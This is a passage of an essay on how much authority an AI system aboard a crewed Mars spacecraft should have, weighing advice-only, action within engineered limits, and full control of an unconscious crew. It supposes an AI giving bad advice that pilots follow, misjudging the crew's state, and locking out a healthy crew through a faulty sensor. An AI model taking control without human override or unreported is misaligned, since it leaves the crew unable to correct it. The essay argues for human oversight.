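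A Mars crew would have a similar difficulty. In Parisi and colleagues' scenario, where the 2013 cooling failure happens on the way to Mars, the four astronauts already have more work than they can comfortably manage. An AI adviser could give them excellent instructions that nobody is free to carry out. Some of them would also follow bad instructions, as several pilots did when an AI recommended Hanover. Requiring a person to operate the valves on the AI's advice is therefore a weaker protection than it seems, especially when that person is busy.

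Letting the AI act within checked limits would relieve the crew of some of this work. It could adjust fans by itself and start the standby scrubber if the casing was closed and the power supply could carry both scrubbers. It would need approval to switch off the only scrubber running. NASA-STD-3001 already calls for different levels of automation for different tasks, and warns that more automation can reduce errors and workload but also weaken people's awareness and skills.

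Engineers have to choose the limits in advance, so in an emergency they did not anticipate, the limits may forbid the right action and the crew would lose time lifting them. Still, if the limits keep the air breathable, the crew will usually have time to correct a misread order. That is a good reason to let the AI act only within limits while so little is known about how often an AI misreads a crew.

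The case for full control is strongest when the crew can't act at all. NASA already requires a crewed spacecraft to start an abort by itself during launch if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person could not react quickly enough. NASA-STD-3001 also requires automation to keep the ship safe if it prompts a person to take over and nobody does.

These powers are narrower than they may appear. A launch abort is a planned response to conditions that engineers chose beforehand, and a ship can make itself safe without deciding where to go next. A primary AI in charge of an unconscious crew might have to diagnose a new fault, choose which equipment to sacrifice and keep the ship running for days. It would have no orders to misunderstand, but nobody could correct its judgement.

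The AI could also misjudge the crew's condition. Four astronauts who don't answer may be unconscious, asleep, or in a module where the microphone has failed. The AI should sound an alarm and wait as long as the fault allows before it takes over, and anyone who wakes up should be able to take back control with a physical switch. NASA lets the crew override software except when doing so would be catastrophic. If the AI decides when that exception applies, a faulty sensor could lock out a healthy crew, much as software stopped the pilots from using reverse thrust after landing. Engineers should define the exceptions before the flight and build them into a simpler system.

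NASA exempts automation from all the requirements in that part of NASA-STD-3001, including the override requirement, when a failure would do harm too quickly for a person to intervene. That condition is harder to judge than the absence of a crew. Taken literally, the exemption also covers data recording, which takes up nobody's time and would be essential afterwards. A better rule would let the AI take a short list of emergency actions without approval, such as closing a hatch during a rapid leak, but still require it to record and report them.

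An AI that takes over from an unconscious crew doesn't have to be as reliable as one that takes routine orders. If everyone will die unless something acts, an AI that succeeds half the time is far better than none. But the same AI would be a poor choice for replacing scrubbers on an ordinary day, when an alert crew can do it safely by hand. Engineers would therefore need a separate assurance case for each use, and a switch between the two modes that the AI cannot trigger on the basis of its own confidence alone.
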